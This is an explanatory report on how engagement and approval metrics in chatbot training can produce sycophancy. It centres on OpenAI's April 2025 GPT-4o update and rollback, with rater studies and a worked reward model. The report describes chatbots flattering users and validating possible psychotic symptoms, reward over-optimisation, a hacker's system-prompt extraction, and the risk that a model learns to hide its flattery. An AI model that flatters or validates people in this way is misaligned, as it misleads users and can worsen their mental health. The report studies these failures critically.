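# Engagement, sycophancy and dependence in chatbots, and the reported cases of psychosis and suicidal ideation

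## How chatbots are trained and measured, and what the clinical words mean

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude help people write, program and look things up, and many people also talk to them about their lives. Companies design companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, to act as a friend, partner or fictional person. Some heavy users of both kinds have come to rely on a chatbot for comfort. Doctors, relatives and journalists have described other users who developed delusions or suicidal thoughts while using one, or whose illness grew worse, and bereaved families have sued chatbot companies.

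One explanation for the reported harms is that companies measure how much people use and like a chatbot, and tune it accordingly. On this account, the tuned chatbot flatters people, which leads them to use it more, come to depend on it and in some cases come to harm. Each step is a separate causal claim, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

### From text predictor to assistant

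A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. Developers determine most of those settings in pre-training, by running an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting the settings so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes one such body of text, Dolma, which holds three trillion tokens, 85% of them from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

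A model at this stage continues text rather than conversing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3, which has gone through the later stages of training, gives George W. Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

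Those later stages are called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model questions paired with good answers and adjust it to predict the answers. At OpenAI, people write some of these answers and existing models write others, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm changes the model so that highly rated answers become more likely and poorly rated ones less so. Each score is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules for the model, and whether users like it. The weight the company gives each signal affects how the chatbot behaves.

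Human ratings enter through a stand-in. Nobody could read every answer that reinforcement learning produces, so developers ask people to compare a smaller number of answers in pairs, and then train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual form the reward model gives every answer a score, and the predicted probability of a choice depends only on the gap between two scores:

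P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred; a two-point lead raises the higher-scored response's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The reward model therefore captures what raters chose, which may not be what served them. Lambert writes that when a model is optimised too hard against such a stand-in, its score usually keeps rising while the real quality of its answers peaks and then falls. Developers call this over-optimisation. They limit it by penalising the model for drifting far from its starting point, though Lambert considers the problem unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned approximation. Lambert lists sycophancy as a symptom, but a better reward model would not remove every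 cause of it. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, even a perfectly accurate reward model will pass that preference on.

### What product teams measure

Companies also track how people use the finished product. Daily active users is the number of different people who use it on a given day. Retention is the share who come back after a set time. *Sports Agent* (2026), a description of a chatbot for sports data, counts users towards seven-day retention only if they return exactly seven days after their first active day. Session length is harder to measure because people leave apps open and walk away, so *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, capped every session at 120 minutes. The thumbs-up rate is the share of replies for which users press the approval button. None of these measures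 shows whether people come back because the chatbot helped them or because they could not stay away.

To find out whether a change to a chatbot affects engagement, a team runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the new version or the current one and compares the two groups. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with the AI characters that people chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test ran for a week, typically with 10% of traffic on each version. Meta measured engagement breadth, the average share of the test's time periods in which a user was active, and engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. If half of a group chats every day and the other half never does, breadth is 50%, and depth is the average amount of use in the first half only. Seven of the eight models released after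 the public launch raised both measures, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Because people are assigned to versions at random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the version. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes over the same period. *Sports Agent* reports that seven-day retention was 2.39 times as high in October 2026 as in July, after its developers had improved the system, but the sporting calendar had also changed between those months.

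Even a sound A/B test shows only whether people use the chatbot more, on average, within a week or so. It doesn't show why, and an average gain can hide serious problems among a few users. OpenAI's test of a GPT-4o update looked favourable, but the company withdrew the update in April 2025 and later wrote that its tests had lacked the right signals for sycophancy.

A metric can shape a model through selection or training. Selection is simpler, since a team just builds several versions and keeps whichever wins the A/B test. If flattering versions win, flattery accumulates even though nobody trained for it. Training directly on a metric such as active days is difficult because the count arrives long after any single reply and offers no direct way to adjust the model. Meta's team therefore trained proxy models. One was a reward model, built on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply,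 that supplied the main reward in reinforcement learning. Others predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and the team used those predictions to help pick examples for fine-tuning.

One version went wrong in the way Lambert describes. On conversations from real users, the reward model, used in training as a stand-in for engagement, scored that version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. This was well above the usual range, but depth of use fell by 2.9%.

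### Sycophancy

Sycophancy in a chatbot is the tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. The term does not imply that the chatbot wants something, as a human flatterer usually does. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) traces the behaviour to training objectives that favour agreement and validation.

The most obvious form of sycophancy is flattery, as when a chatbot calls a clumsy first poem a masterpiece. Another is agreement with false claims. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees counts as sycophantic only if it answers 6 when asked neutrally; otherwise, its mistake is in the arithmetic. A third form is validating feelings or plans without examining them, as when a chatbot assures an angry user that the anger is justified or applauds a decision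 to resign tomorrow.

A model can show one of these forms of sycophancy without the others, so one that keeps its correct arithmetic answer when a user disputes it may still endorse a reckless plan. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that agreement and praise can also occur separately. Validation is the hardest form to measure, because a question such as whether to leave a marriage has no reference answer.

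*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) classes support for the user as sycophantic when it displaces independent judgement, and treats politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy as acceptable. For example, if a user is sure that the neighbours are spying on him, replying "that sounds frightening" is empathetic, but replying "you are right to be on your guard" is sycophantic.

### Dependence and the clinical words

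A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if they rely on it for comfort or company and this reliance either causes distress when the chatbot is unavailable or displaces other parts of their life. An example is a student who talks to a companion chatbot every night, stops answering friends and panics during an outage. Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence, because a programmer may spend six hours a day writing software with a chatbot without relying on it for comfort or company.

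A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite evidence against it and that their culture does not share. The American psychiatric manual DSM-5 therefore excludes articles of religious faith from its definition, which *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* quotes. A man has a delusion if he is certain that newsreaders are sending him coded messages and takes every denial as confirmation. Kiran and Chaudhury (2009), in *Understanding delusions*, distinguish delusions from overvalued ideas, which are unreasonable beliefs that the person doubts at least a little. The two can look alike in a transcript, because a user who half believes he has found a new law of physics may type much the same sentences as one who cannot be persuaded otherwise.

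Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. According to Oxford Health's public information page *Psychosis*, the two main symptoms are delusions and hallucinations, and disordered thought is another. A woman who hears voices that nobody else hears, and believes they belong to people plotting against her, has both main symptoms. AI-associated psychosis is psychosis that begins or worsens during heavy chatbot use. The term does not specify a cause and is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychiatrists disagree about whether the popular label "AI psychosis" suits cases that consist mostly of delusions.

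Mania is a period of elevated mood, little sleep and unusual energy. Someone might sleep three hours a night for a week, feel magnificent and put his savings into a plan to end world hunger. Delusions can come with it. In *Understanding, treating, and renaming grandiose delusions*, an interview study of people with exaggerated beliefs about their own powers or identity, one man described numbers coming to him very fast as he came to believe he was Einstein reincarnated. *The emerging modern face of mood disorders* notes that psychotic symptoms are not uncommon in bipolar disorder, the illness most closely tied to mania. This makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot caused an episode. A person entering a manic episode may sit up all night typing to a chatbot because he is already ill, and the lost sleep may then make him worse.

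Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. The definition in the National Center for Health Statistics' *Suicidal Ideation* includes these thoughts whether or not the person has a plan. Suicidal planning is narrower and means that a person has begun to work out the details, for example by choosing a day. A count of people with suicidal ideation therefore covers a much wider group than a count of people with plans. Having a plan is also different from intending to carry it out. The Columbia scale, a clinical tool that appears in Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, places the combination of a specific plan and some intent to carry it out at its most severe end.

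### The proposed causal chain and the evidence that can test it

The commercial explanation has five steps. A company trains or selects models on a measure of use or approval. This makes the model more flattering. Flattery leads people to use the chatbot more often or for longer. In some people, heavier use turns into dependence. Dependence then does harm, because the chatbot displaces sleep, friends and medical help, or because nobody is left to contradict a false belief.

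Companies want products that people enjoy, which gives them an incentive to make chatbots agreeable, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) argues. The brief also quotes OpenAI's rule that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them", but a company can have such a rule and still train for sycophancy by accident. Meta's paper is direct evidence of the first link in the chain for one social product. It is much weaker evidence for the third, since instruction-following rose from 59.2% to 84.8% over the same series of models, and people may have chatted more because the characters worked better.

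Loneliness or illness may be a cause of heavier chatbot use rather than a result of it. A single validating reply to a person in crisis might also do harm without any heavy use or dependence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Company account | Whether the company trained or selected on a metric, and what it noticed afterwards | What the company left out; often, which of several simultaneous changes did the work |
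| Training experiment | Whether rewarding approval or use makes a model more flattering | That any company used the same recipe |
| Randomised trial | Whether a flattering chatbot changes people's use, judgement or dependence | Rare or slow harms; effects on people too ill to take part |
| Chat log | How a belief or attachment develops turn by turn, and which replies come before longer use | What the person would have believed without the chatbot; most of what happened offline |
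| Case report | Whether a clinician saw illness and heavy use together, and in what order | How common this is; whether the illness would have come anyway |
| Legal complaint | What the plaintiffs allege at each link, sometimes with messages or internal documents | That the allegations are true; what the unquoted messages contain |

Chat logs are especially easy to over-interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may be more likely both to exchange them and to stay longer.

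A randomised experiment can separate those possibilities. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot instructed to support participants' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. Both had the same instructions on tone, formatting and style, so a difference in outcome comes from the affirmation, not a warmer tone.

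Trials can be too small to detect rare harms, even ones that would affect many people. If a chatbot triggered a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000 (a hypothetical rate), a trial with 1,000 people in each group would most likely record no such cases, because the expected number is 0.1. The same rate among the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in spring 2025 would mean 50,000 people. Harms that rare tend to surface first in case reports and legal complaints, which have no comparison group.

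## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept adjusting it over the following year. One update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company first explained what had happened in a short post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and published a longer explanation on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke anonymously, so the company's posts are a useful check on what they said.

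### How OpenAI chose the update

In its early years OpenAI did not judge its work by how many people used it. Nick Turley, who joined in 2022 after product jobs at Dropbox and Instacart and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries how that changed. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some of Turley's colleagues objected because they thought a demonstration succeeded if it impressed people, whether or not those people used it again. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing the next update to GPT-4o.

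Engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. They wanted a model that was better at science, coding and less defined skills such as intuition. They kept a handful with the highest scores on tests of intelligence and safety, then compared these in an A/B test on some of ChatGPT's users. The winner came to be known among staff as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Neither the employees nor the company has said how large the difference was.

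HH still had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model at length and judge whether it behaves as the company intends. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. One member told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

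OpenAI describes a vaguer warning than the employees do. It says some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. This difference affects how to judge the decision to launch, since the employees' account implies that the team had already identified the fault, whereas OpenAI's implies that it had only a suspicion to weigh against good metrics.

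According to both accounts, OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable test results and launched HH because the users who had tried it responded well. A week later, the company described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI knew about the risk before the update. In 2021, a researcher had described models that pursue human approval above all else, and in 2022 Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

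### Release and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, subtle changes in manner made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reproduced the announcement by Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

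Users began posting examples of absurd flattery almost immediately. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other exchanges were more worrying. Georgetown Law records a report from a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." This sycophantic reply validated someone who may have been describing symptoms of psychosis. These examples are screenshots and recollections that users chose to share, so they show what the model could produce but not how often it did so.

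OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend and decided on Sunday that the update had failed. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April the company began replacing HH with an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after the emergency change. The old prompt instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the extracts are genuine, some of the flattery came from an instruction that was easy to change. OpenAI later wrote that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does, which fits its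 decision to replace the whole model a day after changing the prompt.

OpenAI told users that the replacement, a late-March version that staff called GG, was more balanced. Yet Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. The company did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in February 2026, also reports that the restored model remained sycophantic.

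These dates limit what HH can explain, because it was ChatGPT's default for only about four days. Many of the users whose delusions the Times described had talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months, so most of their conversations must have involved other versions. In March, before HH was released to the public, Altman and other executives were already receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Anyone who blames GPT-4o for a user's illness therefore has to look at the versions before and after HH, about which OpenAI has disclosed much less.

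### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI traced the failure to a combination of several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and more recent training data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company's early assessment was that each may have helped tip the model into sycophancy once they were combined.

OpenAI's explanation of the update gave most attention to a new reward signal, built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also press thumbs-up for answers that please them. If someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, a signal for accuracy favours the reply that points out the lack of customers, while the thumbs signal may favour the reply that calls the plan inspired. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the reply with the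 higher combined score, so adding a signal can change which reply the model learns to give, even if the existing signal stays the same. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

ChatGPT's memory can carry details from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI had seen cases in which this made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

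The employees gave the Times a simpler explanation. They said that teams in a hurriedly assembled war room examined the changes that went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The company's post also singles out user feedback, but it is more cautious about the other changes. The company could settle which changes were responsible by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and comparing the results, but the post does not report such an experiment.

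The diagnosis has a larger gap. The thumbs signal was new in April, but GG, which came out a month earlier, was also sycophantic. The signal may explain why HH was worse than GG, but something else must explain why GG was sycophantic.

Earlier training on users' preferences is a plausible cause of the model's sycophancy. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that a shift towards user feedback helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to people involved in the training, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train the model. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". The article also reports that early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning,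 but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick one. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but its popularity encouraged engineers to keep using them.

GG was also popular on LM Arena. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted that it had just taken second place there. This rank shows that GG was good at winning the kind of comparison on which OpenAI was training, but it does not prove that GG flattered people, since people also prefer answers that are clearer or more correct.

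The public record is not entirely clear about when OpenAI began training on user feedback. The developer Simon Willison was surprised by the 2 May post because it seemed to mean that OpenAI had never before trained on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data it had collected for years. But the company's first post had described this feedback as a routine part of teaching its models. Both could be true if OpenAI had used the data in some weaker or less direct form before April, but it did not say so in either post.

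### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests, in which a model answers a prepared set of questions before any user sees it, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but none measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime, but also included questions about suicide and health. A model can pass all of these tests and still congratulate a person on a bad decision, because the person has no harmful intent and may never use a word that marks the conversation as dangerous. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror the user, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

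The A/B test had a different weakness. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. HH's training had already rewarded it for thumbs-up responses, so getting many of them in the test was not independent evidence of quality.

Flattery may also please people more at first than later. Someone may press thumbs-up on one enthusiastic response to an essay but realise after twenty that the praise means nothing. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

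Even a longer test could easily miss serious harm to a few people. Take a test with 100,000 users on each version, and suppose that 0.07% of those on the current version are in some kind of mental health crisis. (This is the share of users in whom OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania; the size of the test is hypothetical.) That makes 70 people. If the new version raises the number by a fifth, it affects 14 more:

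100,000 × 0.0007 = 70, and 70 × 0.2 = 14

If all fourteen people stopped using ChatGPT, the share of the group who returned would fall by 0.014 percentage points, and nobody would notice. Counting the crises directly would help only a little, since two groups with the same risk would differ by 14 or more crises about a quarter of the time. Across ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, the same increase in risk would affect 70,000 people.

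Harm to users could even look like success when measured by return rate. The Times describes users who came back every day for many hours as their delusions grew. Each of them would have improved the new version's figures in an A/B test.

### What OpenAI optimised for

Critics say that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT for engagement. This could mean that the company trained the model on daily use, trained it on users' approval, or chose between finished models partly by how often people returned, and the evidence for each is different.

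Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on daily use. Daily use is not on the company's published list of reward signals, but the list ends with "and so on", so it could still have been one. A company can also train on a stand-in for future use, as Meta did with its characters, but none of the employees in the Times or Journal articles describes OpenAI doing this.

OpenAI admits in its posts that it trained on users' approval, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. The Journal's sources say it also used people's choices between paired answers. Approval is a judgement on a particular reply, whereas daily use depends on everything that brings a person back, including habit, work and loneliness. The two can still rise together. One person who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that the shift to user feedback produced a "'wow' bump" in daily active users on OpenAI's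 internal dashboards. That suggests training on approval increased use, though ChatGPT was growing quickly for other reasons and the article does not give figures for the increase.

The claim about selection rests mainly on the four employees who said that people were more likely to return to HH each day. OpenAI's own account is consistent with theirs. OpenAI says that "usage patterns" are among the results it examines in A/B tests, and it attributes the launch to positive signals from users, without specifying which. Return rates were at most part of the reason for choosing HH. The candidates had already passed tests of intelligence and safety, and users also preferred HH's answers in direct comparisons. OpenAI might therefore have chosen HH even if nobody had looked at return rates.

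OpenAI denies that it wants to keep people hooked. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, and the company describes its aim as "healthy engagement". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people have done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

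This is a reasonable defence of using return rates as one measure among several. But return rates count a person who comes back for reassurance that a delusion is true the same as one who comes back for help with spreadsheets, and in April 2025 they favoured a model that OpenAI found unacceptable within days. Judging whether engagement is healthy requires another measure, which OpenAI's release process lacked at the time.

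### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before releasing a model;
- treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give hands-on testing more weight;
- let volunteers try some models in an extra "alpha" phase;
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests;
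- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for much more.

OpenAI kept its promise about testing, at least for its next major model. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the model that replaced it, where lower is better. OpenAI also checked random samples of responses during early A/B tests, which gave it information the April test had lacked. With the new model, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. When OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer, it said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted by a user in the developer forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test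 of emotional reliance in October 2025.

All these results come from OpenAI's own measurements, and the company also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. That may teach a model to avoid only flattery that the scoring procedure detects. Before the April rollback was complete, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had told Goldman that developers who try to train sycophancy away might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, calls subtler sycophancy a large short-term improvement but predicts that this approach will fail in the long term.

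OpenAI has kept its promise about known limitations less well. It listed some for a voice update in June 2025, including odd changes of pitch and unintended sounds. Its notes on four updates to its Instant models between February and May 2026 describe better tone and style but mention no limitations in how the models behave. One of these updates, in March 2026, reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which encourages users to send another message. The notes do not explain how the model came to use such phrasing. The notes up to August 2026 also do not mention an alpha phase.

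It is hard to establish whether concerns about behaviour now block launches, because release notes cover only the models that were released. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, when automated monitoring found more flagged content. This is evidence of attentive monitoring after a release, but it doesn't show whether such concerns would stop a model from being released in the first place.

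OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user signals would not have too much influence. It has not explained how it measures long-term satisfaction. If the measure is whether people keep coming back, the correction would bring training closer to the metric that helped to select HH. In December 2025 Altman instructed staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said that it should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues report that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from its popularity. Daily use had also remained a target, with a "Code Orange" memo in October setting a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

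## Experiments that train models on approval and engagement

An experiment can change only the training target, whereas OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once. Companies have run such experiments on real users, but they measured engagement or approval rather than sycophancy. Most of the research that measured sycophancy did not involve real users.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

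Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company tried to make the app more engaging. They started with GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, and fine-tuned it on novels, because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a second, much smaller model to predict whether a reply would engage the user. For each message, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one that the second model rated most likely to engage the user.

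With this method, called best-of-N sampling, Chai filtered the chatbot's replies for engagement but did not train the chatbot itself.

Chai took its labels from users' behaviour, so it needed no paid raters. One filter predicted whether the user would keep writing, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a new one, and a third predicted both. The company tested each filter on a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared each group with users of the unfiltered chatbot.

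| What the filter predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative changes, with margins of about 4.5 points either way. If a hypothetical 10% of users still returned to the unfiltered chatbot, the third filter would have raised that to about 13%.

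The filter that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest people, so a company that optimises for long conversations may not be optimising for retention. A filter that predicted the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. Since 84% of ratings were already four stars, avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones.

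Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen replies were more flattering. In Meta's work on its AI characters, Nie and colleagues found that over 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Some of that change may be sycophancy and some may be better manners, but the team did not report a measure that would separate the two.

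### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether raters prefer replies that agree with the user. They used 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. The model correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of pairs that were not used to fit it.

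Whether a reply matched the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters chose it. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

The team next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. They collected 266 popular misconceptions and wrote replies to a user who believed them. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe, because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. People who judged the replies also became less reliable as the misconceptions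 grew harder, even though they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked and repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling on an earlier model, that model repeated such mistakes less often and was less easily swayed by users' suggested answers.

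More recent evidence suggests that people dislike candour more than they enjoy extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions and 198 others get feedback on emails, each with one of four randomly assigned versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test that repeatedly challenged the chatbots' answers, the version instructed to prioritise accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

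Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, but with about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed a small difference. Training on ratings like these would push a candid model towards flattery but would do little to make an ordinary chatbot flatter more. The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic, though, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test.

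### The mathematics of adding approval to the reward

A short calculation shows when a reward for approval increases sycophancy. Suppose a developer gives each reply y the reward r(y) + λu(y). Here r is the primary reward, for qualities such as accuracy, u is the user's approval and λ is the weight on approval. The developer also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, π₀, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The model that does best under these terms gives reply y with probability

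π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp((r(y) + λu(y)) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each reply by the total over all possible replies gives probabilities that add up to 1. Each reply's old probability is raised or lowered according to its reward. When β is small, the penalty is weak and small differences in reward change the probabilities a lot.

If the developer raises λ slightly, the probability of each reply changes at the rate

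dπ(y)/dλ = π(y) · (u(y) − ū) / β

where ū is the average approval of the model's current replies. Replies with above-average approval become more common and the others become rarer. Now let s(y) measure how sycophantic each reply is. Multiplying both sides by s(y) and adding up over all replies gives the change in average sycophancy:

d(average s)/dλ = Cov(s, u) / β

The covariance, Cov(s, u), is positive if the more sycophantic of the model's current replies tend to get more approval. Putting more weight on approval then makes the model more sycophantic. If users preferred candour, the covariance would be negative and the same training would reduce sycophancy.

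Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan and the model has only two possible replies. The candid reply has r = 1.0 and u = 0.5, and the flattering one has r = 0.8 and u = 0.9. The starting model gives each half the time, and β = 0.1. With no weight on approval (λ = 0), the candid reply leads by 0.2. Dividing by β gives 2, so the odds in its favour are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the trained model gives it 88% of the time. At λ = 1, the candid reply totals 1.5 and the flattering one 1.7, so the odds reverse and the trained model gives the flattering reply 88% of the time.

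| Weight on approval, λ | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 12% | 88% |

At the bottom of the table, the primary reward is still higher for the candid reply, but approval now outweighs that difference. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that its April changes weakened the influence of the primary reward. The result also depends on the other numbers. With a stronger penalty on drift, β = 1, the frequency of the flattering reply would rise only from 45% to 55%. If the primary reward for the flattering reply were lower, at 0.5, the model would still give the candid reply 73% of the time at λ = 1.

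*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves related results for a single reward learned from human comparisons. When training pushes only gently towards high reward, sycophancy rises if replies that endorse a user's false belief have a higher average reward than replies that correct it. When training pushes harder, the averages are no longer enough to predict the change, because a few flattering replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest. The change also depends on the starting model, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood.

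The paper also traces the learned reward back to the raters' preferences. The reward favours agreement if the raters' log-odds of preferring agreement to correction are positive on average, so strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters favour the agreeing reply 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten, and favour the correction 95% to 5% in the tenth. The nine contribute about 0.2 each and the tenth about −2.9, so the total is negative and the learned reward favours correction.

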